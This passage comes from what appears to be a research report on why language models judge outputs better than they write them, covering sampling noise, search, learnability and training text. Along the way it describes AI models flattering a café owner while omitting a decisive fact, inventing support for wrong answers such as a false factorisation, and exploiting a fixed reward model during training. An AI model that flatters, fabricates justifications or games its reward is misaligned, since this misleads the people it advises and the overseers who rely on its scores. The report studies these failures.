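| Claims: Llama 8B | 21% | 43% | 15% |
| Claims: GPT-4o | 38% | 63% | 45% |

The judge's raw score was 22 to 31 points higher than the writer's in five of the six comparisons, and slightly lower in the sixth, GPT-4o on the scenarios. After the correction, only GPT-4o on the claims still judged better than it wrote, by about 7 points. Mistral's raw score on the scenarios was 31 points higher for judging than for writing, but its judging was no better than choosing labels at random. The correction is rough, because the three labels may not have been equally common. The judges had also been told the false assumption, so even GPT-4o's remaining advantage may not come from judging.

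Guessing also distorts the results of the logic task, where judges only had to say whether a conclusion followed. Llama 8B scored 3% as a writer and 51% as a judge, an apparent gap of 48 points. But GPT-5 was perfect in both roles, and no other model scored above 56% as a judge, which is close to what guessing would achieve if half the conclusions followed. GPT-4.1 scored 69% as a writer and 41% as a judge. Several models also repeatedly broke the required answer format, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

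The wording task is the fairest comparison. It tested whether a model knows, for example, to write "the sun" rather than "a sun", because there is only one. The writer saw a short German story with a gap and chose between two words supplied in the prompt, such as "the" and "a". The judge saw the story with one of the words filled in and said whether it was appropriate. Neither prompt gave away the right answer. All 14 models took this test:

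| Model | Writer | Judge | Judge minus writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 28% | 99% | +71 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 42% | 98% | +56 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 62% | 100% | +38 |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 96% | +36 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 92% | +25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78% | 100% | +22 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 78% | 97% | +19 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75% | 92% | +17 |
| Prometheus-14B | 64% | 80% | +16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 99% | +2 |
| Llama 8B | 45% | 32% | −13 |
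| GPT-5 | 100% | 86% | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% | −18 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 20% | −29 |

On average, the models scored 84% as judges and 68% as writers, a gap of about 16 points even though the formats were so close. Some of the gap comes from answers the researchers' program couldn't read. OLMo-2-13B had the largest gap, but only 38% of its choices as a writer were readable. Among the eight models with at least 97% readable answers in both roles, the average gap was about 9 points. Six of the eight judged better than they wrote, by 2 to 25 points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but misjudged some of the finished sentences.

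Because the models had two options in both roles, neither easier guessing nor the inequality can explain the 9-point gap. The results for individual words suggest a different cause. When "the" was right, many models were nearly perfect as judges but no better than chance as writers. When "a" was right, most of the gap disappeared, and some models were slightly better as writers. Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that the gap is clearest where the right word conflicts with the one a model tends to write by default. Earlier work found the same preference for "a" in older models. The models may be copying the story, which itself uses "a".

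A default of this kind would also explain an odd result for GPT-4o. It chose the right word for only 64% of the items it had judged correctly, but for all of the few it had misjudged. Judging a sentence to be wrong evidently didn't stop it from writing the same sentence. The café reply could be a similar case if the model writes praise by default.

Matching the formats therefore removes nearly all of the judge's advantage in the maths and trivia comparisons. In the wording task, a modest advantage remains, and its size varies widely between models. Random sampling can't have produced this advantage in the open-weight models, because Sieker and Zarrieß turned sampling off for them. Most studies sample randomly when the model writes its answers, and some of the weak answers in Underwood and colleagues' study may have been unlucky draws.

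## Removing sampling noise

Most studies of the gap sample the model's answers at random, so some of the bad answers may be due to chance. An unlucky draw can occur at many more points in a long reply than in a one-word verdict.

### How a random draw goes wrong

Before drawing each token, the program raises every possible token's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ (tau) is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

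Truncated sampling removes the unlikely tokens instead. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to at least p. If p is 0.9, the "So long and thanks for" example loses only "that", because "all", "the" and "your" already add up to 0.92. Song and colleagues combined nucleus sampling with temperature, using a p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7.

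Suppose that at every step a model gives a sensible token a probability of 0.999 and a bad one 0.001. The chance that a 500-token text contains no bad token is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Each of the other texts contains at least one token to which the model gave a probability of only 0.001, so the model may well detect the mistake when it evaluates the text. Sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers the bad token's probability to about one in a million, so about 99.95% of texts contain no bad token.

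A wrong answer can also be fairly likely. Suppose that, on some question, a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to a single wrong one. One draw is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 draws about 75%, and the majority of 101 draws about 98%. If each answer is a single token, greedy decoding is always right. But if the probabilities are reversed, the majority of 11 draws is right only about 25% of the time, and greedy decoding is never right. On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, the model would score 50% on average with any of these methods. Removing noise makes a model more consistent, which raises its score only if its most likely answers are usually right.

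Varied answers don't prove that the model would get the question right without sampling noise. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Greedy decoding would have produced a single date, but probably not the right one.

### When one slip leads to another

The 61% figure assumes that slips are independent, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that they aren't. According to the paper, only about 5% to 10% of tokens, such as those that state a fact or make a logical connection, matter much to whether a long text is right. After a mistake at one of these tokens, the rest of the text tends to stay consistent with it, so errors cluster. At one slip per thousand tokens, a 500-token text contains half a slip on average. If slips came in runs of ten, about 95%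 of texts would be clean, though the rest would be much worse. The paper draws on other researchers' results and includes no new experiments.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as they received one word per turn. They also replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, even though their score depended only on whether they had added the latest number correctly. Models with more than 200 billion weights had the same problem, but reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not.

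Models can also recover from a mistake. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of models with between 7 billion and 671 billion weights. All the models corrected some of the errors, in one case with the words "Wait a minute, let me double-check that", but all except DeepSeek-R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

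Models can correct their own slips, which makes a slip less harmful than the simple calculation implies, but they also tend to build on errors, which makes it more harmful. A researcher therefore can't work out the effect of noise from the slip rate alone, and has to remove the noise and see what changes.

### Running the test

The researcher repeats the comparison between generation and evaluation in three ways:

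- **Greedy decoding** removes the randomness from each step.
- **Majority voting** draws many answers and takes the most common one. This works for numbers or multiple-choice answers, but not for letters to a café owner, which are all worded differently.
- **Best-of-n by the model's own probability** draws n answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability as a whole. The model doesn't have to be asked for a verdict.

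The verdicts need the same treatment. Suppose the writer is right in 60% of draws and the judge in 90%, an apparent gap of 30 points. If the researcher takes the majority of 11 draws for each role, the writer is right about 75% of the time and the judge almost always, so the gap is about 25 points. Taking a majority for the judge but only one draw from the writer would widen the gap to about 40 points. Noise in the verdicts can also hide a gap. Song and colleagues drew only one verdict per answer to save computing time, so their filters probably removed fewer errors than the models could have found.

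Greedy decoding can't be combined with a gap measured by filtering, because it leaves the filter nothing to choose between. Take the two questions above, where the right answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose the model is a perfect judge. Filtering sampled answers raises accuracy to 100% on both, a gain of 40 points on the first and 60 on the second. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, right on the first question and wrong on the second, so the filter has no mix of right and wrong answers to separate. The filtering gap is then zero on both questions, however well the model judges. Comparing the model's answers directly with its verdicts would still show a gap on the second question, where it gives an answer that it would reject.

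### What happens when the noise is removed

The table shows how many percentage points models gained on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, when researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.25. The Qwen2.5-7B and Phi results come from *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026). The others come from *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which used 200 of the problems.

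| Model | Type | Gain from lower temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | base | 13.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | post-trained | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | post-trained | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | post-trained | 0.6 |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | post-trained | 0.0 |

Noise lowered the base models' accuracy a lot and the post-trained models' accuracy very little. The exact sizes depend on the set-up and the subject. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) found a gain of 13.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.8 for the Phi model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Talwar and colleagues found that a lower temperature added 2.8 points for the Qwen base model and slightly lowered the post-trained version's score.

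These results suggest that sampling noise could account for much of the gap measured in a base model at temperature 1, but little of the gap in a post-trained chatbot. Song and colleagues tested base models, so noise may have contributed to the gaps they measured, although their main patterns held across a range of temperatures.

Some gaps clearly survive greedy decoding. One is the average 9-point gap in Sieker and Zarrieß's wording task, where most of the models ran with sampling turned off. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found another in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. Under greedy decoding, both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", were usually wrong, and then made up support for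 the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but it recognised that 13 is not a factor when asked separately. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9.

The test favored the judges because each checked one narrow claim, and every claim was false, so a model inclined to say "no" would have scored well. But the result shows that a damaging early token needn't be an accident of sampling. "No" was the models' most probable opening to the question about 9,677 and others like it, so greedy decoding produced it every time. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, error rates fell to zero on one set of questions, at most 10% on another, and at most 30% on the third, which suggests the models had mainly needed to reason before committing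 to an answer.

The café reply could have the same cause. If "What a fantastic idea" is the model's most probable opening, the model will start with that flattery every time the randomness is turned off.

### Good answers that are hard to find

A gap that survives greedy decoding may still come from the way the program picks tokens. Suppose a model can open its reply to the café owner in two ways. A sober opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the same reply. A gushing opening has a probability of 0.6 and leads to one of three equally likely replies, each with an overall probability of 0.2. The sober reply is therefore the most probable single reply, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks the more probable opening.

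| Method | Chance of the sober reply |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 40% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Best of 10 draws by the model's own probability | 99% |

Greedy decoding picks the more probable opening without checking how probable its continuations are. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) prove that greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable text only when that text has a probability above one half. A maths answer with a probability of 0.6 may not meet this condition, because the 0.6 may be split among thousands of differently worded solutions. Majority voting avoids the problem by counting all the solutions that reach the same answer.

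Huang and colleagues use this difficulty to explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. A program can easily compute the probability of a finished text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most probable text is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts just ten tokens long. Huang and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the texts get longer. A model can therefore rank good answers highly and still rarely produce them. They use the term "sharpening" for shifting a model towards the answers it already ranks highly.

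This search problem is different from sampling noise, which makes the output depart from the model's most probable choices. Greedy decoding removes that noise, but it makes the search problem in the café example worse. Random draws help there by supplying different replies to rank.

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat a single random draw for every combination of model and task they tried. It also beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, though not for every model. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 draws. More draws sometimes made the results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the method favoured short answers. Each extra token lowers a text's total probability, so an answer that skips the reasoning can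 outrank one that includes it. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

Karan and Du used another method, called power sampling, to find probable answers. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, which makes likely answers even more likely. With a power of 2 in the café example, the sober reply gets a weight of 0.16 and each gushing reply 0.04, so the sober one has a 57% chance of being chosen. There are too many possible answers to calculate this directly, so the program repeatedly rewrites part of its answer from a random point and tends to keep the more probable version.

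On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a temperature of 0.25 and 74.8% with power sampling. About three-quarters of the total gain came from lowering the temperature and the rest from a better search. Power sampling needed almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a newer version that cuts the delay more than tenfold, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports close to normal speed by developing several candidate answers in parallel.

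Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained models to give such answers in a single attempt, without showing them any correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 78.5% at the lower temperature, up from 70.1% before training. Lowering the temperature of deepseek-math-7b-rl did not improve its score, but the training raised it from 47.1% to 51.5%. This suggests that a better search could avoid some of the errors that remain after sampling noise is reduced.

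Talwar and colleagues are more sceptical about power sampling. They found that existing samplers didn't reach their target distribution, and that just keeping high-probability answers gave most of the same gains. When they trained models to match the distribution more closely, results improved for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the base version collapsed into very short answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues avoided this partly by adjusting their scores so that stopping early brought no advantage. Both papers support the view that models are better at ranking answers than at finding them, but a text's total probability is a flawed way to rank it.

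Ranking answers by the model's probabilities often works worse than ranking them by its verdicts, as in the three comparisons by Rodriguez and colleagues described earlier. Running best-of-n twice on the same answers, selecting once by probability and once by verdict, would show how much the verdicts add. Any gain from selecting by probability reflects a search problem, and any further gain from using verdicts needs another explanation.

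None of these sampling studies measured flattery. The closest test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares replies to everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Karan and Du found that lowering the temperature reduced Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.1% to 5.3%, while power sampling raised it to 8.6%. A simple test for the café reply is to draw 20 replies and rank them by probability, adjusted for length. If the honest replies rank highest, the problem is poor search. If the flattering replies rank highest and the model still calls them dishonest when asked, neither noise nor poor search explains why it flatters.

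## Checking whether judging is the simpler thing to learn

Some gaps remain even when the two questions are equally easy and the answers contain no sampling noise. One possible reason is that the rule for recognising a good output is simpler than the rule for producing one, so a model needs less training to learn it. This can be true even when both tasks have the same number of possible answers. Suppose a judge chooses between two finished letters to the café owner, while a writer chooses between two opening words for a letter. Either would be right half the time by guessing. But the judge only has to look at what the letters contain, while the writer has to know what kind of letter each word is likely to lead to.

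To test this explanation, a researcher can train one copy of a model to judge and another to write, using the same examples, then repeat the training with fewer examples or smaller models. If judging is simpler to learn, the judge should need less data or a smaller network than the writer. The two main experiments on this question each cover part of this test.

### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

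The idea has a well-known parallel in computer science. A program can check a proposed Hamiltonian cycle through 20 points in about 20 steps, by confirming that the route visits every point once and follows only existing links. Finding such a route can mean searching through up to 60 million billion possibilities. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly belong to a class called NP, and those it can also solve quickly belong to P. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic has published a computer-checked proof by its Claude model of an algebraic counterpart of this conjecture, but the original question is still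 open.

A faster rule isn't necessarily a simpler one, though. A program that finds Hamiltonian cycles can be almost as short as one that checks them, because it can try every order of the points and check each, but it is far too slow. A language model does a limited amount of computing for each token, so it can't run that search before writing the first point of the route. It would have to learn shortcuts, which make the rule for generating complicated.

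Long arguments may work the same way. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes generation as finding a chain of deductions that is consistent from start to finish, and verification as checking whether a given chain is valid. A checker can take the steps one at a time, while a writer has to choose steps that will eventually lead to the conclusion.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect judging to be easier to learn. Davidson and colleagues note that learning the boundary between two categories is generally easier than learning a full distribution of outputs. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a more exact result by Setlur and colleagues for problems with many different correct solutions. As the number of training examples n grows, the error from using a verifier shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the error from training a generator directly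 shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred times as many examples would cut the verifier's error to a hundredth and the generator's to a tenth.

Judging isn't always simpler to learn than generating. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) prove results in both directions. One uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a suitable signature scheme exists, there are sets of texts that a program can efficiently learn to classify but not to generate. Under another standard assumption from cryptography, there are also sets that a program can efficiently learn to generate but can't efficiently learn to classify if an adversary chooses the examples one by one. With randomly chosen examples, it can learn to classify these too. So we can't tell from theory alone whether judging or generating is simpler to learn for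 summaries or honest letters.

### The same data used in two ways

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle about two post-training methods. Both use pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The direct method adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely. The two-stage method first uses the pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model ranks them, and the main model trains on the rankings.

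The two-stage method adds no new human opinions, because the reward model learns people's preferences only from the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods should produce the same model if the reward model and the writer can represent the same set of rules and training always finds the best one. Yet the two-stage method usually works better in practice.

The researchers studied the puzzle with summaries of forum posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Each model first trained on about 117,000 example summaries. The direct and two-stage methods both started from that checkpoint and used about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model was the same network with a new final layer that gave a single score. In the two-stage method, the writer produced 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new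 training pair. Both methods used the same training algorithm and settings. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the direct method's. A round of two-stage training also improved models that had already completed direct training.

Swamy and colleagues examined five other explanations before turning to simplicity:

| Possible reason for the advantage | Why it doesn't seem to be the whole story |
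|---|---|
| New samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the original data |
| Direct training lets the model drift too far from its starting point | Both methods used the same penalty for drifting |
| Extra samples make the training problem easier | Nearly tripling the training set barely changed the result |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The two-stage method still improved directly trained models when one model had written all the training summaries |
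| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | They did, but they were also better on familiar text, which itself needs explaining |

Their own explanation is that judging a summary takes a simpler rule than writing one. Neural networks often learn simple rules from relatively few examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The reward model can therefore learn a good rule from the available comparisons. The second stage then only has to find a model whose summaries score well by that rule, while direct training has to search among all possible models.

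The most direct evidence comes from changing the size of the reward model. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the model that wrote them did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. We would expect this if a small network is enough to learn the judging rule. But the model wrote the summaries at a temperature of 0.1, so they were probably very similar, and even an excellent reward model may not have been able to pick one much better than the rest.

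Swamy and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. If the two-stage method wins because judging takes fewer examples to learn, direct training should catch up once there is enough data. In their tests, the two-stage method's lead stayed at 10 to 12 points whether they used a small fraction of the data or all of it. They suggest that fully learning to write summaries would take far more comparisons than they had. That is plausible, but the prediction that the lead will eventually disappear remains unconfirmed.

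### Trying to remove the gap

A stronger test uses tasks where judging should be about as complicated as writing. If the two-stage method's advantage comes from judging being simpler, it should disappear on those tasks. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first was to ask for two-word summaries. To see why length matters, suppose a reply is a single token and a reward model gives each possible token a score r. A standard formula turns the scores directly into a writer's probabilities:

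probability of token a = e^r(a) ÷ the sum of e^r over all possible tokens

For a longer reply, the writer needs a score for each opening, and this depends on every way the reply could continue:

score of an opening = log(the sum of e^r over all replies with that opening)

Suppose one opening leads to a single reply with a score of 2 and nine with a score of 0, and another leads to ten replies with a score of 1. The exponentiated scores sum to about 16.4 for the first opening and 27.2 for the second, so the writer should choose the second 62% of the time, even though the best single reply begins with the first. A judge of finished replies doesn't need to learn these sums, but a judge of unfinished replies does, which makes its task as complicated as writing.

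Writing a two-word summary requires very little foresight. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and chose the better summary in each. The two-stage method then raised the win rate by about one point at most, as the simplicity explanation predicts. But shortening the summaries also greatly reduces the number of possible answers, so this result alone can't show that the simpler rule was what mattered.

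The second test kept the summaries at full length and made the judging rule more complex. Swamy and colleagues replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. To apply this rule exactly, a judge has to know the reference summary for each post. A writer who knew the reference summary could copy it, so judging is no simpler than writing under this rule.

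This time the two-stage method brought no improvement. A second round of direct training raised the score slightly, so the models hadn't already reached the maximum. This test avoids the problem with the two-word summaries, because full-length summaries have just as many possible wordings as before. Its weakness is that a forum post doesn't determine the exact words of its reference summary, so the reward model may simply have been too inaccurate to help. That would still support the idea that the two-stage method depends on an easily learned rule, but it wouldn't show that judging and writing were equally hard.

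Together, the two tests make simplicity a good explanation for why two-stage training does better on summaries. They are less direct evidence about a chatbot's verdicts, because the judge was a network trained specifically to score summaries, not a model answering a question such as "Is this reply honest?"

A newer result also favours training with a judge. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained on the verdicts of a judge with 20 billion weights scored 84.2% on an instruction-following test. A model trained to imitate the outputs of a network six times larger than the judge scored 81.9%. The training methods differed, so the gap may not be because judging is simpler.

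### Learning to check without learning to write

The Hamiltonian cycle experiment described at the start of this report is the clearest case of a model that learned to check but not to generate. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues gave Pythia-1B descriptions of networks that each contained at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Each training pair had one correct cycle and one ordering of the points that wasn't a valid cycle.

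They trained two kinds of judge. The explicit judge had an extra layer that produced a score, like the reward models in the summary experiment. The implicit judge had no extra layer, and its score for a route depended on how much training had raised the model's probability of writing that route. On new networks, the explicit judge picked the correct route 98.0% of the time and the implicit judge 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the model used as the implicit judge still wrote no correct routes.

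It may seem strange that a network can assign higher scores to correct routes and still never write one. The implicit score is

r = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

where β (beta) is a fixed positive number. Suppose training should put every correct route five units of β above every incorrect one. It can do this by multiplying the probability of each correct route by e^5, or about 148, and leaving the incorrect ones almost unchanged. If the model originally had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct route, it now has a chance of about one in seven million. The judge can be perfect while the writer remains useless. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds generally: becoming a reliable implicit judge need only multiply the chance of a correct answer by a constant.

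The experiment shows that a model can learn to check without learning to generate. It doesn't measure how much harder generating is to learn, because the training only taught the model to rank routes. To measure that, a researcher would also have to train a copy of the model to write correct routes and count how many examples it needed.

The experiment also challenges part of Swamy and colleagues' case. They found that implicit judges of summaries were less accurate than explicit ones, and argued that an implicit judge has the harder job of learning the writer's rule. But on the routes, the implicit judge was slightly better, even though it had not learned to write them. Razin and colleagues instead blame implicit judges' heavy reliance on particular words. They trained both kinds to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, then reworded the replies. The explicit judges still chose correctly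 every time, but the implicit judges did so only about 2% of the time. The lower accuracy of implicit judges is therefore weak evidence that judging is simpler. The tests with small reward models, two-word summaries and ROUGE-L don't depend on this comparison.

A small network also isn't always enough to judge well. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge answers to hard maths problems. Training improved the accuracy of a judge with 32 billion weights by 10% but barely improved one with 1.7 billion. Like the small models that couldn't check a Sudoku grid, the smaller judge may have lacked skills that checking requires. A rule for judging answers can be simpler than the rule for solving the problem and still be too complicated for a small model.

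### Is checking easier in general?

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike states the optimistic view as a general principle: evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a large program written by a language model. A person would struggle to find every bug in it, but if another model points out a possible bug, the person can more easily tell whether it is real.

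*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) lists many tasks that are easier to check than to do, such as solving a crossword or building a website like Instagram. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what makes a solution good, and the check is fast, accurate, easy to run on many solutions at once and able to rank them by quality. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing, for example, an answer key for a maths test or automatic tests for a program.

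Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking someone else's sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet invented in a minute would take years to test.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues against the view, which he attributes to fellow researcher Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy. As evidence, he uses things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one in depth, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice them when he bought the products, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the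 same problem, because they won't know which flaws to look for.

The disagreement is partly about two different claims, that judging is difficult and that it is easier than producing. Both can be true, since someone who can't spot the flaws in a refrigerator would probably find it even harder to design a better one. A comment on Wentworth's essay makes a similar distinction, arguing that the fair comparison is between checking and generating things of equal complexity. The generation-evaluation gap requires only that judging be easier than producing. Wentworth's argument matters more for whether anyone can rely on the evaluations, because a model can judge better than it writes and still miss the most serious faults.

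Judging is sometimes harder than generating. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. A writer can stick to examples it understands, while a judge may have to assess whatever someone else has written. This problem is smaller when a model judges its own work, because it only has to assess the kinds of things it writes.

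In that situation, the evidence from maths favours judging. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to difficult problems, then compared their verdicts with human marks. With a few exceptions, the share of correct verdicts was higher than the share of correct steps. The models weren't just approving every step, as that would have made the two shares equal. Guessing could still explain some of the advantage on problems where fewer than half the steps were correct.

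### Honesty, harm and long-term consequences

The comparison with NP requires a definite test that a solution must pass, and many questions of value don't have one. One commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves the buyer's own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a test for that, and even a perfect simulation of the buyer wouldn't supply one, because neither what people say they want nor what they choose always matches their long-term values. Another commenter replies that this isn't a computational problem at all, since nobody can describe even a very slow procedure that would solve it. Calling such a question "outside NP" therefore gives little indication of how hard it would be for a model to learn to answer it.

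Some questions about honesty come closer to having a test. A short rule would catch much of the extravagant praise in the reply to the café owner. But that rule is also easy to follow when writing, by leaving the praise out. As with ROUGE-L, a model that has learned the judging rule has little more to learn before it can write by it. A simpler judging rule is therefore a weak explanation for why a model flatters the owner.

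The missing fact in the café reply is harder to spot. To notice it, the judge has to compare the 900 coffees with the 400 villagers, which the writer failed to do. Checking becomes easier only if someone points out the problem, as with the bug in Leike's example. Checking everything the reply does say may take longer than writing it, as Wei observed of essays. So some failures of honesty are easier to recognise than to avoid, while others take about as much work either way.

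Similarly, recognising a particular danger may be simpler than giving safe advice, but confirming that advice contains no danger may be harder. Suppose a reply recommends ten medicines. If someone names two that may interact dangerously, the judge only has to check that pair. To approve the whole reply, it has to check all 45 pairs. A cautious writer can avoid most of this work by recommending one familiar medicine.

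A judge has the least to learn from when it evaluates long-term consequences. Like Wei's diet, the advice about the café could take years to test. The café may fail three years after the owner signs the lease, and even then bad advice may not be the reason. Developers instead train judges on opinions that people can give immediately, such as thumbs-up ratings. The simplest rule that fits those ratings may be that people like praise. If so, it is a disadvantage that judging is easy to learn, because the model quickly learns the wrong rule.

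Training a model against such a judge can make the problem worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that accurate, easy-to-run checks that are hard for a model to exploit exist today only in areas such as formal proofs, running code and games. It cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a model trained against a fixed reward model kept scoring higher, while the true quality of its outputs rose at first and then fell. A reward model may judge ordinary replies well and still give undeservedly high scores to the unusual replies that the model being trained learns to produce.

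Even a perfect check of one quality may miss another. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model of language generation, that access to a perfect validity checker isn't by itself enough for a generator to learn which valid outputs are valuable. The café reply, for example, could contain only true praise for the location, the menu and the owner's enthusiasm, pass a fact-check, and still lead the owner to sign a ruinous lease.

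The summary and Hamiltonian cycle cases don't show how quickly a model can learn to judge honesty or to write honestly. A direct test would use a few thousand business plans, each with one honest and one flattering reply, labeled by people with no stake in the plan. One copy of a base model would learn to choose the honest reply from each pair, and another would learn to write honest replies. Independent readers would compare the two copies on new plans after different amounts of training. To give both copies the same chance of guessing correctly, the writer could also choose between two supplied replies, as in the earlier tests. If both copies learned equally quickly, a simpler rule for judging would be an unlikely cause of the gap, and the model's pretraining text or its post-training would be more likely causes.

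## Tracing the gap to the training text

A model may be better at judging honesty than at being honest because of the text it was pretrained on. This idea has two versions. In the critique version, models learn to judge from text that makes judgements, such as reviews, corrections and moral commentary. In the exposure version, any text about a subject, critical or not, teaches a model to recognise true statements about it before it can produce them.

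The two versions predict different results when developers change the training text. If the gap comes from criticism in that text, removing the criticism should make the model a worse judge and leave its writing much the same, while adding more should widen the gap. If the gap comes from exposure, it should depend on how much text on a subject the model was trained on. With almost none, the model should be unable to judge or write. With some, it should be able to judge but not write, and with plenty it should be able to do both, which would close the gap.

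### What correct examples can't teach

The critique version has some support from theory. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a learner that sees only valid texts. The learner has a list of possible rules, each of which says which texts are valid, but it doesn't know which rule is true. Valid texts arrive one at a time, in any order, until every valid text has appeared. Nobody tells the learner whether its own texts are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that it can still reach a point after which every new text it writes is valid. This holds for any list of rules that someone could number first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. (For some larger collections, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that no learner can be sure of writing even one valid text.)

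An example with whole numbers, adapted from one in the paper, shows why writing can be easy. Under one possible rule, every whole number is valid, including negative ones. Every other possible rule sets a minimum, as in "−5 and above" or "−6 and above". Suppose the learner has seen every number from −5 to 100. It can safely write 101, because 101 is valid under every rule that fits the examples, but it can't tell whether −6 is valid.

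Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, instead gave the learner a judge's task, which is to work out whether a model ever produces invalid texts. The learner can check whether the model would produce any particular text. They proved that, with only valid examples to learn from, this task is exactly as hard as working out the true rule, which Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown to be impossible for most lists.

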